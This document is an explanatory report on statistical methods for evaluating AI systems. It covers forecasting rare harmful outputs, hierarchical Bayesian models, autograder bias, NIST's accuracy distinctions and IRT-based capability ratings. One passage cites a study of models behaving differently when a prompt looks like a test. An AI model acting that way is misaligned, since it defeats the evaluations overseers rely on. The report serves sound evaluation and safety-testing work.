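Suppose, as an invented example, that in a test of 1,000 requests, the riskiest 1% each have at least a 10⁻⁶ probability of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest 0.1% have at least a 10⁻⁴ probability. On the fitted line, the exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, when requests become ten times rarer. It then shrinks to 2.67 for the riskiest of 10,000 requests and to 1.78 for the riskiest of 100,000. An exponent of 1.78 means a probability of about 1 in 60, so a large deployment would probably include a request that often produces harmful answers.

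Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions on how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the results for 10,000 to 90,000, then compared the forecasts with the actual results. In most of these experiments, they measured the probability of one particular harmful answer because they could calculate that probability without sampling thousands of responses.

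Forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores. But many of the probabilities were tiny, and the average absolute error was below 0.02. In a more realistic test that sampled actual answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the method predicted whether any request would produce harmful instructions more than half the time, and 75% of these predictions were correct.

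Underestimates are the more dangerous error for a release decision. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, much better than the simpler method's 72% but far above the 5% that a 95% upper bound would allow. The method also gives no interval around its forecast. Developers can use it as a warning that a test with no failures is misleading, but a low forecast does not certify that a system is safe.

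The experiments also assumed that test and deployment requests come from the same distribution and that attackers do not adapt. The largest simulated deployments had 500,000 requests, so forecasts for billions depend on the line staying straight well beyond the data.

Measuring elicitation probabilities by brute-force sampling takes a lot of computation. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered once with its most probable wording, but to 74% at least once in 10,000 samples.

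Angell and colleagues use *importance sampling*, which needs fewer samples than brute force. They alter the model's internal activations to create an unsafe version, sample answers from it, and weight each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model is to give it. If the unsafe version gives an answer 1 time in 10 and the original 1 time in 100,000, each occurrence counts as 1/10,000 of a failure. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The brute-force estimates they used for comparison are noisy at that level, since 10,000 samples would contain only about one harmful answer. An outside evaluator can't use this method on a closed model without access to its activations and output probabilities.

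Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking changes in wording could shift a request's risk by several orders of magnitude. A precise estimate for one wording is a poor guide to real use, so evaluators still need a broad sample of requests. OpenAI has simulated deployment with realistic prompts, but *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that this approach loses resolution when failures are very rare.

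*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) examines why the forecasts go wrong. Random noise in the highest scores usually makes the forecasts too high, and a bend in the line can make them too high or too low. If deployment includes a rare kind of request that the test lacks, the forecast tends to be too low. The paper proposes training models so that small samples predict their highest risk scores more accurately. This could make forecasts more useful, but a model that fails predictably may still fail too often, and a new kind of request can cause failures that the forecast missed.

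## The UK AI Security Institute's hierarchical Bayesian models

Tests of AI agents often produce many small groups of results, and analysing each group alone gives very wide intervals. In May 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities, published a framework for analysing such groups together. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) gives two main reasons for the framework. Agent tests are nested, with trials grouped into tasks and tasks into domains such as coding or reasoning. A single task can also use hundreds of dollars' worth of computation, so an evaluation may yield fewer than 20 results.

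Averaging results across all domains hides the differences between them, while analysing each domain separately leaves little data for each estimate. A hierarchical model estimates all the levels at once, and each group's estimate draws partly on data from the other groups.

### One model in full

One of the paper's models concerns GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI assistants at three levels of difficulty. For each combination of system i, difficulty level d and task j, it treats the number of successes in n trials as

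successes ~ Binomial(n, p)

log(p/(1 − p)) = system_i + difficulty_d + task_j

The symbol ~ means "follows the distribution". If the system effect is 0.5, the difficulty effect −1.0 and the task effect −0.3, the log-odds are −0.8, which gives a 31% chance of success. A test with several domains would have a domain effect in place of the difficulty effect.

The effects have their own distributions (slightly simplified here):

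- system_i ~ Normal(μ, σ_system), with σ_system ~ HalfNormal(1)
- difficulty_d ~ Normal(ν, σ_difficulty), with σ_difficulty ~ HalfNormal(0.1)
- task_j ~ Normal(0, σ_task), with σ_task ~ HalfNormal(0.5)

The averages μ and ν have normal priors centred on zero. Each σ measures how much the effects in its group differ, and its half-normal prior allows only positive values. With a scale of 0.5, the prior gives a 95% probability that σ is below about 1.

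The posterior has no simple formula, so HiBayES uses Markov chain Monte Carlo to draw thousands of sets of plausible values from it. It runs four independent sequences of draws, called chains. The analyst checks that the chains agree, that they contain enough effectively independent draws, and that the sampler reports few or no "divergences", which are signs that it failed to explore part of the distribution. These checks test only whether the computation worked. To test whether the model describes the data well, an analyst can simulate new results from the fitted model and compare them with the real ones. The paper mentions this check but does not carry it out.

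### Partial pooling

The model shares information by *partial pooling*, which pulls each group's estimate toward the overall average. Suppose the average success rate over many domains is 60%, true domain rates have a standard deviation τ of 10 points, and tasks within a domain have a standard deviation s of 30 points. For a domain with m tasks, the estimate is

w × (domain average) + (1 − w) × (overall average), where w = τ²/(τ² + s²/m).

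| Tasks in the domain | Observed average | Weight w on its own data | Partially pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30% | 0.25 | 52.5% |
| 27 | 30% | 0.75 | 37.5% |

Three tasks are weak evidence that a domain is unusual, so its estimate moves most of the way to 60%. The same formula gave how much of a selected variant's lead on Arena was genuine. A full hierarchical model also estimates τ, s and the overall average from the data, and works in log-odds.

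Pooling improves estimates on average across domains but can hide a domain where the model's success rate really is different. If a model succeeds on 10% of dangerous tasks overall and 60% in one domain with three tasks, pooling with the same weights lowers the estimate for that domain to 22.5%. An evaluator looking for dangerous capabilities should therefore also report the unpooled result and add tasks in that domain.

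### The three worked analyses

Luettgau and colleagues first analysed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to 1,257 coding and 6,768 reasoning questions. Their hierarchical model estimated 47% accuracy on coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% on reasoning (83% to 85%). The plain average of all answers is 78%, because most questions tested reasoning, while the hierarchical estimate of overall performance is about two thirds, midway between the two domain scores. The difference comes mostly from how the domains are weighted, and an evaluator could get the same weighting by averaging the two domain scores.

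The paper also reports that conventional error bars are much narrower than the hierarchical intervals, but it compares bars of one standard error with 95% intervals, which are naturally about twice as wide. The standard formula gives 95% intervals of 44% to 50% and 83% to 85%, almost the same as the hierarchical ones. With this much data, the hierarchical model barely changes the domain estimates.

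The second analysis compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on four benchmarks. In both the ordinary t-tests and the hierarchical model, GPT-4o was better on DS-1000, a coding test (47% to 53%, against 34% to 40% for Claude), and on BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions (80% to 83%, against 75% to 78%). Both analyses could have been more precise, because the two systems answered the same questions but the t-tests were unpaired and the hierarchical model did not include an effect for each question.

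Luettgau and colleagues also propose treating two systems as equivalent if one system's interval lies wholly inside the other's. This rule is unsafe. If A's interval is 78% to 82% and B's is 50% to 95% because B had few trials, the two count as equivalent even though B could be much worse. The Institute's later papers use a stated equivalence margin instead.

The third analysis used 11,650 results from four systems on GAIA to test whether more reasoning effort (more computation spent before answering) improves performance. Systems usually solved a task on every attempt or on none. Under a Binomial model with a 50% chance of success on every attempt, all ten attempts would have the same result on only 0.2% of tasks. In a *Beta-Binomial* model, the success rate itself can vary. If that rate is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100%, all ten attempts would have the same result on 18% of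 tasks.

The paper chose between statistical models using the Widely Applicable Information Criterion (WAIC), which estimates how well a model would predict new data and penalises needless complexity. A Beta-Binomial model that included reasoning effort scored better than two Binomial models, one with reasoning effort and one without. The paper does not compare two Beta-Binomial models that differ only in whether they include reasoning effort, which would be the cleanest test of that term. The estimated effects are more direct evidence. More effort helped o3-mini at all three levels of difficulty, and helped o1 on easy and medium tasks. The effect for o1 on hard tasks was uncertain because the interval included zero.

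*Benchmarks as Random Variables*, by Buran and Čadek, also supports using the Beta-Binomial for repeated runs. The model fitted results from a mathematics competition and a test of agents markedly better. Using it hardly changed the ranking, but standard approaches substantially understated the uncertainty.

### The 2026 comparison on nested data

*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, presented in 2026 at the machine-learning conference ICML, compares the hierarchical model with three simpler methods on question-and-answer benchmarks and an agent benchmark. It also tests the methods on smaller amounts of the agent data.

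| Method | How it treats nested data |
|---|---|
| Standard confidence interval | treats all results as independent |
| Item-level bootstrap | redraws single items at random |
| Cluster bootstrap | redraws whole groups, each with all its results |
| Hierarchical Bayesian model | estimates variation at each level and pools partially |

The first two methods ignore the nesting and gave biased estimates of performance, which could lead an evaluator to find significant differences between systems where none exist. The cluster bootstrap accounts for the nesting, but its estimates shifted substantially as the amount of data changed. The hierarchical model's estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data.

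The cluster bootstrap works poorly when there are few groups, because a few odd redraws can dominate the result. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), which examines whether models behave differently when a prompt looks like a test, had only 20 items with 84 answers each. For one effect on harmful answers, the standard test gave a p-value of 0.025 and the cluster bootstrap gave 0.18. The effect had the same sign in 99.5% of redraws, but in a small fraction of redraws harmful answers almost never varied, which made the standard errors unstable.

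The fourfold figure is good evidence that the estimates are stable, but not that they are accurate. A tight prior keeps estimates stable when data are scarce, even if it holds them at the wrong value. The estimates can't be checked against the true effect of reasoning on a real benchmark, because nobody knows it.

If nobody has recorded which prompts are related, a model can infer the groups from similarities in their text. Llewellyn and Gray, in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, did this for tests of resistance to attacks and reduced the average error by between 4% and 73%.

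### Estimating the grader's bias in the same regression

Grading adds another source of error when a language model, or *autograder*, marks the answers. In July 2025, Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, extended the Institute's framework to estimate an autograder's bias and the systems' quality together. For grades from 1 to 10, the central equation is

underlying score = β₀ + β₁(grader) + β₂(system) + β₃(grader, system)

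The model also estimates the cutpoints that divide the underlying score into the ten grades, so the step from 5 to 6 need not equal the step from 9 to 10. β₁ measures how strict or lenient a grader is. β₃, an *interaction*, measures whether a grader favours a particular system, such as one from its own company.

An invented example, using average grades for simplicity, shows why both terms matter:

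| Grader | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 6.0 | 6.5 |
| Autograder | 6.0 | 5.5 |

The autograder is half a point stricter than the human on average. Adding half a point to its grades corrects this, but A still scores higher, while the human prefers B. Only the interaction between grader and system captures this disagreement. The average system effect is also misleading, because the two preferences cancel to zero. If human judgement is the standard, the decision should be based on the model's estimate of the difference between A and B in the human's grades.

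When there are many graders, partial pooling estimates one average for humans and another for autograders, and individual graders vary around their group's average. This helps when some people have graded only a few answers. The same regression can include a term for answer length, as Arena's adjustment does.

Dubois and colleagues used only simulated data, so their examples show what the method can detect, not how biased real autograders are. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) applied a related statistical model to nine language models that rated real examples of possible hate speech. The language models differed systematically from human raters in severity, in their use of the rating scale and in their sensitivity to the group targeted. Severity matters most when different judges grade different systems. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns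 that a system with a lenient judge can then outrank a better one.

### Correcting machine grades with a few human ones

*Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects machine grades without a model of why the grader errs. A machine grades many answers, and people grade a small random sample that the machine also grades:

estimate = (average machine grade on N answers) + (average of human minus machine grade on n answers)

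Suppose an autograder passes 80% of 10,000 answers. On a separate random sample of 300, it passes 8% that people fail and fails 2% that people pass. The correction is −6 points, so the estimated pass rate is 74%. Its variance is the sum of the variances of the two averages:

0.16/10,000 + (0.10 − 0.06²)/300 ≈ 0.00034

The standard error is therefore 1.8 points. The 300 human grades alone would give one of 2.5 points, so the machine grades add as much precision as about 270 more human grades. The machine grades alone have a standard error of only 0.4 points, but their estimate is 6 points too high.

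This correction works for any autograder if the human-graded answers are a random sample. Its precision depends on how often the human and machine grades agree. If they disagree too often, the corrected estimate is noisier than one based on the human grades alone, though later versions prevent this by giving poor machine grades less weight. When two systems are compared, people have to grade answers from both, because the autograder may favour one.

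Prediction-powered inference is safer for estimating a single pass rate or difference, because it requires fewer assumptions. The regression is more useful for finding where a grader goes wrong, or for combining many graders with few grades each.

### Dependence on the prior

Luettgau and colleagues defend the use of priors by arguing that analysts state them openly, so others can criticise them. They recommend using mildly informative priors and checking before the analysis that a prior implies plausible results. But they do not report how their own results change under different priors.

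The choice of prior could matter a lot in a small test. In the first worked analysis, the standard deviation between domains had a half-normal prior with scale 0.1, which puts 95% probability on values below 0.2 in log-odds, or about 5 percentage points around a 50% success rate. Claude's coding and reasoning results differed by 1.8 in log-odds, but with 8,025 questions, the data easily outweighed the prior.

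Now suppose each domain had 20 questions, and Claude got 9 right in coding and 17 in reasoning, a gap of 40 percentage points. In an approximate calculation, the same prior shrinks the estimated gap to about 2 points. With a prior scale of 1 instead of 0.1, the estimated gap is about 30 points. A developer relying on the first analysis would conclude that Claude was almost equally good at both. Evaluators should therefore rerun a small analysis with several reasonable priors and treat any conclusion that changes as unsettled.

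### False confidence

A hierarchical model can also give intervals that are too narrow. In simulations from Pilditch's *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), 94% credible intervals from two hierarchical models contained the true success rate only about 80% of the time. One of the models had the same form as the process that generated the data, so a badly chosen model cannot fully explain the shortfall.

Pilditch attributes the shortfall to limited data and to the indirect way of estimating the population average. The second cause probably accounts for nearly all of it. The intervals appear to describe average success on the items tested, while the simulation's true value is the average over all possible items. In this simulation, differences between items and random variation over ten trials per item contribute equally to the variance. Leaving out the differences between items makes an interval too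 narrow by a factor of √2, so a 94% interval covers the population value about 82% of the time. The average interval width also fits this explanation.

An evaluator can get the wider interval from the same kind of model by including the variation from new items. Software may not do this by default, so a report should state which quantity its interval covers.

Different statistical models can also give different estimates of where variation comes from. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) analysed several agent benchmarks to estimate how much of the variation arises because particular systems do well on particular tasks. A Bayesian model put this share at 1% to 11%, while a method with fewer assumptions about the form of the data put it at 40% to 57%. A credible interval from either analysis does not account for the possibility that the other is right.

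### The skill it takes

Luettgau and colleagues rate hierarchical models as hard to check, while a t-test takes one line of code. According to the AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* documentation, the software is for analysts who have already explored their data and proposed candidate models. It makes an analysis easier to repeat and audit, but the analyst still has to choose the effects and priors.

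The computation can also fail. Pilditch found that a Beta-Binomial model, the type HiBayES recommends for agent tests, produced 73,646 divergences when the true success rate was exactly 0% or 100%, compared with 8 for an alternative that gives each item its own log-odds. This is a problem for safety tests, where evaluators often hope for a success rate near zero. For comparing two systems on one large benchmark, Miller's paired method is usually better.

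### What a decision gains

An analyst can use the posterior draws to estimate the probability that system A beats system B by a margin that matters for a decision. The probability that A leads by more than 3 points, for example, is the share of draws in which it does. For the BoolQ results, the published intervals imply about a 98% probability that GPT-4o leads by more than 3 points, but only about 50% that it leads by more than 5. The evidence is therefore evenly balanced for a buyer who would switch only for a 5-point gain.

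The same calculation helps near a safety threshold. Luettgau and colleagues imagine a developer who becomes concerned once a system's success rate on a dangerous test exceeds 25%, and ask whether 24.9% should count as harmless and 25.1% as risky. Suppose a system succeeds on 3 of 20 independent tasks, or 15%. With a flat prior, there is still a 19% probability that its true rate is above 25%. If releasing a dangerous system is ten times as bad as restricting a harmless one, the developer should restrict a system whenever this probability exceeds 1 in 11, or about 9%. The developer should therefore restrict this system, even though its observed score is well below the threshold.

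Separating tasks from trials also shows how reliable a system is. A 50% average could mean that an agent always solves the same half of the tasks, or that it solves every task half the time. On a randomly chosen task, the first agent has a 50% chance of succeeding five times in a row, and the second has about a 3% chance. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) derive uncertainty estimates for both the average and reliability measures like this one.

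Hierarchical models can also reduce the number of trials a test needs. Pilditch's software stops a test once the credible interval is narrow enough or has stopped shrinking. In nine evaluations of about 200 items, with ten trials per item, it would have saved 57% to 97% of the trials and changed the score by an average of 0.6 points on a 100-point scale. It would save less in tests with fewer trials per item.

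If a release rule approves every system with at least a 95% posterior probability of being safe, at most 5% of its approvals will be wrong only if the priors and the model are about right. Before adopting such a rule, an evaluator can test it on simulated systems with known failure rates and count how many unsafe ones it approves.

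## NIST's 2026 report: accuracy on a benchmark and accuracy beyond it

A score of 80% can describe the questions in a test or all questions like them, and the second claim is much less certain than the first. In February 2026 the US standards institute NIST published a report on this difference, numbered AI 800-3. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, define two quantities. *Benchmark accuracy* is a system's expected score on exactly the items in the benchmark. *Generalized accuracy* is its expected score on all potential items similar to those. If x_i is the system's chance of solving item i, then

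benchmark accuracy = (x_1 + x_2 + … + x_n)/n

generalized accuracy = E[x], the average over the whole population of similar items.

The report sets no requirements. Jamison (2026), in *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*, called it guidance, but NIST's own announcement, *New Report*, describes the report's main method only as "one promising approach" and leaves the choice of formula to the evaluator. NIST does urge evaluators to state which kind of accuracy they are estimating and what they assume.

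### Two intervals for one score

Suppose an invented system is tested on a benchmark of 200 items. It always solves 140 of them, never solves 20, and solves the other 40 half the time, so its benchmark accuracy is 80%. The variance of a single result is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Randomness on those 40 items contributes 0.05 of this (40/200 × 0.25), and differences between items contribute the other 0.11.

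A rerun of the benchmark uses the same items, so the standard error of benchmark accuracy includes only the within-item variance. With K trials per item, this standard error is √(0.05/(200K)). For generalized accuracy, Miller's formula also includes the between-item variance, which gives √((0.11 + 0.05/K)/200). The table compares the resulting 95% margins with those from the usual formula, √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the total number of results.

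| Trials per item | Usual formula | Correct for benchmark accuracy | Correct for generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±5.5 | ±3.1 | ±5.5 |
| 8 | ±2.0 | ±1.1 | ±4.7 |

With one trial per item, the usual formula gives an interval of the right width for generalized accuracy but one that is much too wide for benchmark accuracy. With eight trials per item, it gives the wrong width for both. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, the pooled intervals were about half the right width for new problems and about twice the right width for the original 99. The correct interval for new problems was therefore about four times as wide as the correct interval for the original ones. With the intervals for new problems, 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs in their ranking were too close to separate.

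The usual formula does worst when a system is perfectly consistent. Ye describes an extreme case in which a system always solves half the items and never solves the rest. It scores exactly 50% on every run, yet for 200 items the formula gives a margin of ±6.9 points.

Two systems can also differ in benchmark accuracy without a significant difference in generalized accuracy. Call the first system A. Suppose system B always solves 16 of the 20 items that A never solves, but never solves 10 of the items that A always solves, and the two are equally good on the rest. B's benchmark accuracy is then 83%, 3 points above A's. With eight trials per item, the 95% interval for B's lead on these 200 items is 1.5 to 4.5 points, so B would almost certainly lead again if someone reran the test. For generalized accuracy, the interval is −2.2 to +8.2 points. B's lead comes from a 16-to-10 split on 26 items,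 and A could easily have led on a different set of items.

### Three ways to estimate accuracy

NIST compares three methods. The *simple average* takes one result per item and applies the usual standard error. Its interval is valid for generalized accuracy (first row of the table) but too wide for benchmark accuracy.

The *regression-free* method averages several trials on each item and then calculates a separate standard error for each kind of accuracy, as in the second row. It needs at least two trials per item, because one trial cannot show whether the system would get the same result again. Zhou and colleagues found that two or three runs were enough to estimate the two parts of the variance.

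The third method is a *generalized linear mixed model* (GLMM), which NIST uses to estimate generalized accuracy. GLMMs are standard in other sciences but still uncommon in AI evaluation. On GPQA Diamond, the 198 science questions from earlier examples, the three methods gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy. The GLMM had the narrowest intervals, followed by the regression-free method and then the simple average.

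### A GLMM written out

Let p_{i,m} be the chance that system m solves item i on one trial. A simple GLMM is

log(p_{i,m}/(1 − p_{i,m})) = α_m + b_i, with b_i ~ Normal(0, σ²).

Here the fixed effect α_m measures the system's ability, and the random effect b_i measures how easy item i is compared with a typical item. A system whose α is 0.5 higher than another's has e^0.5 ≈ 1.65 times the odds of success on every item. This is also the simplest model in *item response theory*, which places the ability of systems and the difficulty of items on one scale.

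Mandujano Reyes used a similar equation for leaderboards but added the effects directly to the score. This linear model is easier to fit, but it can predict scores below 0% or above 100%, so Mandujano Reyes recommends checking it against a log-odds model when items are marked right or wrong. The UK AI Security Institute's models add priors to a similar equation.

Generalized accuracy is the predicted chance of success averaged over the whole distribution of difficulty. If α_m and σ are both 2, the system solves a typical item, with b = 0, 88% of the time. Its generalized accuracy is only about 78%, because hard items lower the average more than easy ones raise it.

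Two assumptions make the GLMM's interval narrower. The first is that each item has one difficulty, which shifts the log-odds of every system equally, so results from all the systems help to estimate it. The second is that difficulties follow a normal distribution, so the model can correct for a benchmark that happens to contain too few very hard items.

If both assumptions hold, the gain depends on how consistent the systems are. Even with unlimited trials, the GLMM's interval for the 78% system above would be only about 2% narrower than the regression-free one. The gain could approach a fifth if systems got each item nearly always right or nearly always wrong. In that case, one system's results show only whether an item is within its ability, and results from stronger and weaker systems also show by how much. An evaluator testing one system therefore has little reason to prefer a GLMM for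 its precision.

The first assumption fails for some questions. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) flagged 6 of 165 GPQA Diamond questions as suspect. On these, weaker models answered almost at random, while stronger ones tended to choose the same answer, which was scored as wrong. Either the answer key is wrong or the question misleads capable models. In both cases, stronger models are less likely to be marked correct, which the equation above does not allow.

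Even a few such questions matter now that the best scores on the benchmark are close to 100%. In Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, GPT-6 Astra leads with 96.3%, so it misses about seven of the 198 questions. NIST points out that difficulty estimates from a GLMM can help evaluators find problematic questions. This is a good reason to fit one even when it hardly changes the interval.

### Difficulty and consistency across 22 models

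NIST tested 22 frontier models on GPQA Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (23 reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (exam questions in many languages). On GPQA Diamond, chemistry questions were harder for the models than physics or biology questions. A chemistry company should therefore expect lower accuracy than the overall score.

The question writers had labelled the questions by difficulty, from hard undergraduate level to expert level. For the models, however, the median estimated difficulty was about the same in all three groups. NIST suggests that people and models may find different questions hard, or that the labels may be inaccurate even for people.

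Another possible explanation is how the benchmark was compiled. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), GPQA Diamond contains only questions that both expert reviewers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. This rule excludes undergraduate questions that were easy for non-experts and expert questions that either expert missed, so it would weaken the link between label and difficulty even if the labels were accurate.

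A GLMM also divides the variance of the results into a between-item part and a within-item part. In NIST's example from BIG-Bench Hard, a group of models averaged about 83% on both "Penguins in a Table", which asks about small tables of data, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are logically valid. The models' results varied less from one trial to the next on the penguin questions than on the fallacy questions, but more from question to question.

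When right-or-wrong results average 83%, the variance between questions and the variance across repeated answers to the same question add up to 0.83 × 0.17 = 0.14, so more of one means less of the other. The split affects how much a user gains by asking each question three times and taking the majority answer. This does not help a system that always solves the same 83% of questions, but it raises the score of a system that solves every question 83% of the time to 92%. Real tasks fall between these extremes, and repeated asking should help more with the fallacies task than with the penguins task.

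### How the three benchmarks chose their items

A GLMM used to estimate generalized accuracy depends on Miller's assumption that items are drawn at random, as much as the two simpler methods do. Bean and colleagues found that 17.1% of the benchmarks in their survey used any random sampling, while 46.2% selected at least some items by fixed criteria.

None of NIST's three benchmarks is a random draw. GPQA Diamond consists of the 198 questions, out of 448, that met the rule about experts and non-experts. The tasks in BIG-Bench Hard come from a collection of more than 200, and *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) lists the selection criteria, one of which was that the best model of the time had not beaten the average human rater. "Similar items" would therefore have to mean tasks that were hard for the models of 2022, and few people today want to know about that population.

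The effect of selection is easy to estimate for Global-MMLU Lite, which has 200 culturally sensitive and 200 culturally neutral questions in each language. In *Global MMLU* (2024), annotators checked 2,850 questions, drawn at random from each subject of the original MMLU, and judged 28% of them culturally sensitive. Suppose a model gets 90% of neutral questions right and 80% of sensitive ones. It scores 85% on the Lite version but would score about 87% with the mix in the annotated sample. No confidence interval accounts for this shift, but an evaluator who knows each group's share can correct for it by weighting the two groups.

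*VeRA* (2026) provides some direct evidence on whether GPQA Diamond scores carry over to similar questions. Its method generated 871 variants of the benchmark's 198 questions. Sixteen models averaged 79.3% on the originals and 79.4% on the variants, though changes for individual models ranged from a drop of 2.3 points to a rise of 3.5. These results suggest that average scores hold up when existing questions are altered, but the variants cover the same topics as the originals, and language models checked the variants' answers. A stricter test would have new experts write new questions, much as researchers rebuilt ImageNet with new photographs.

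Items can also fail to be independent. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested this with one small model on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems with varied names and numbers. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems, either one from each of 100 templates or ten from each of ten templates. Using ten templates instead of 100 raised the standard deviation of the score from 2.7 points to 9.2, but the ordinary interval stayed about as wide, and its coverage on held-out questions fell from 99% to 54%.

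Variants of the same template gave such similar results (a correlation of 0.74) that the 100 problems provided about as much information as 13 independent ones. A GLMM can account for this with another random effect for the template, although ten templates are too few to estimate its variance well. Qiu instead estimated the correlation from pilot data on 15 other questions and widened the intervals accordingly, which restored coverage to between 93% and 98%.

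Collecting more data does not correct for biased selection. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) simulated an evaluator who was about twice as likely to pick an answer if users had rejected it, and who then analysed the sample as if it were random. The bias remained as the sample grew, and the 95% intervals contained the true value far less than 95% of the time. The paper recommends random sampling, which is often feasible because evaluators decide which tasks to run and grade.

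Evaluators who cannot sample items at random can at least say what their items represent. Zhou and colleagues used the 100 most recent problems from a programming website. They call the wider population of problems "an idealisation" and report intervals for accuracy both on the 100 problems and on that population.

### Which accuracy a decision needs

A buyer needs to know a system's generalized accuracy on the buyer's own tasks. Even a carefully calculated interval for accuracy on questions similar to GPQA Diamond is little help in predicting how well the system will handle a company's customer emails.

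A developer needs both kinds of accuracy. Benchmark accuracy shows whether a change had a real effect on a fixed set of tests, and its narrow interval can reveal small losses. But benchmark accuracy is too lenient a standard for deciding whether to replace a system. Suppose the developer in the earlier example uses B and would accept a loss of up to 5 points to switch to the cheaper A. A passes the non-inferiority test on the 200 test items, where it is worse by at most 4.5 points, but fails on similar items outside the benchmark, where the loss could be as large as 8.2 points.

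Benchmark accuracy is enough for a regulator when the requirement is to answer those particular items correctly. Wang gives the example of a driving theory test with published questions. A regulator could likewise publish a list of emergencies that a medical chatbot must recognise. To judge whether a model has a dangerous capability, however, a regulator needs generalized accuracy and evidence that the benchmark measures that capability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) suggests checking whether a model that does well on one test of mathematical skill also does well on another.

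*Silent Commitment Failure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2026) supports NIST's distinction between benchmark accuracy and accuracy beyond the benchmark, but argues that even rigorous figures for both are insufficient for deploying agents, because they do not show whether anyone can catch the errors. When mistakes have serious consequences, a system that is right 95% of the time and gives warning of its failures may be safer than one that is right 97% of the time and fails without warning.

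## The US government's capability scores for DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2

The US government compares American and Chinese AI using the simplest model in item response theory (IRT), which gives each system one ability and each item one difficulty. CAISI, which is part of NIST, applied it in 2026 to two Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. In its *Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, published on 1 May, CAISI (2026) put that model about eight months behind the US frontier. In July, CAISI found that GLM-5.2, made by the Beijing company Z.ai, had about the same overall capability as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which came out six months before it.

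### From task results to a rating

The chance that model i solves task j is

p_ij = 1/(1 + e^−(θ_i − δ_j)),

where θ_i is the model's ability and δ_j is the task's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. For the DeepSeek evaluation, CAISI fitted this equation to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. IRT specialists call it the one-parameter model, because difficulty is the only thing that distinguishes one task from another. CAISI chose it for its simplicity and its strong predictions. It then expressed the abilities on an Elo-style scale like Arena's, on which 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten.

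CAISI gave equal weight to each of five domains, and to each benchmark within a domain. The table averages the nine benchmark scores it published for four of the models. (The fit also used older benchmarks.)

| Domain | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber (1 benchmark) | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| Software (2) | 79.5% | 69.5% | 59% | 57% |
| Natural sciences (2) | 87.5% | 81.5% | 82% | 80.5% |
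| Abstract reasoning (1) | 79% | 63% | 46% | no result |
| Mathematics (3) | 98.3% | 93.7% | 96.3% | 91.7% |
| Average of domains | 83.1% | 70.7% | 63.1% | |
| Rating, with 95% interval | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 800 ± 28 | 749 ± 46 |

When every system attempts the same tasks, a one-parameter IRT model bases each system's rating only on its weighted average score, so two systems with equal averages get equal ratings even if they solved completely different tasks. For systems with complete results, IRT therefore mostly puts the weighted average on a new scale. It is more useful when results are missing, as with GPT-5.4 mini's abstract reasoning score, or when old and new systems took different tests.

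### Reading the gaps

GPT-5.5 is 460 points above DeepSeek, so its odds of solving any given task should be 10^(460/400) ≈ 14 times as high. GPT-5.5 should succeed 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, and 61% of the time on one that DeepSeek solves 10% of the time. If the two ratings have independent errors, the margin on the gap is √(28² + 28²) ≈ 40 points, which puts the odds ratio between about 11 and 18. Opus 4.6 leads DeepSeek by 199 points, so its odds should be about three times as high as DeepSeek's.

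The gap between DeepSeek and GPT-5.4 mini is 51 points. If the two ratings' errors are independent, the gap's margin of error is √(28² + 46²) ≈ 54, so the interval runs from −3 to 105 and just includes zero. But the errors probably aren't independent, because CAISI estimated all the ratings together. If the fit overestimates the difficulty of some tasks, every model that attempted them gets too high a rating, and this shared error cancels in the difference. A correlation of 0.12 between the two errors would be enough to put the whole interval above zero. CAISI could settle this by publishing an interval for the difference, as Miller recommends for benchmark scores.

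A buyer choosing between these two models may not need to know which is more capable. Even if the errors in their ratings are independent, DeepSeek's overall rating is at worst 3 points lower, a 2% reduction in the odds of success, so it passes any reasonable non-inferiority test. DeepSeek was also cheaper on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI compared costs, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. These figures cover only tasks that both models solved, so they leave out the cost of failed attempts.

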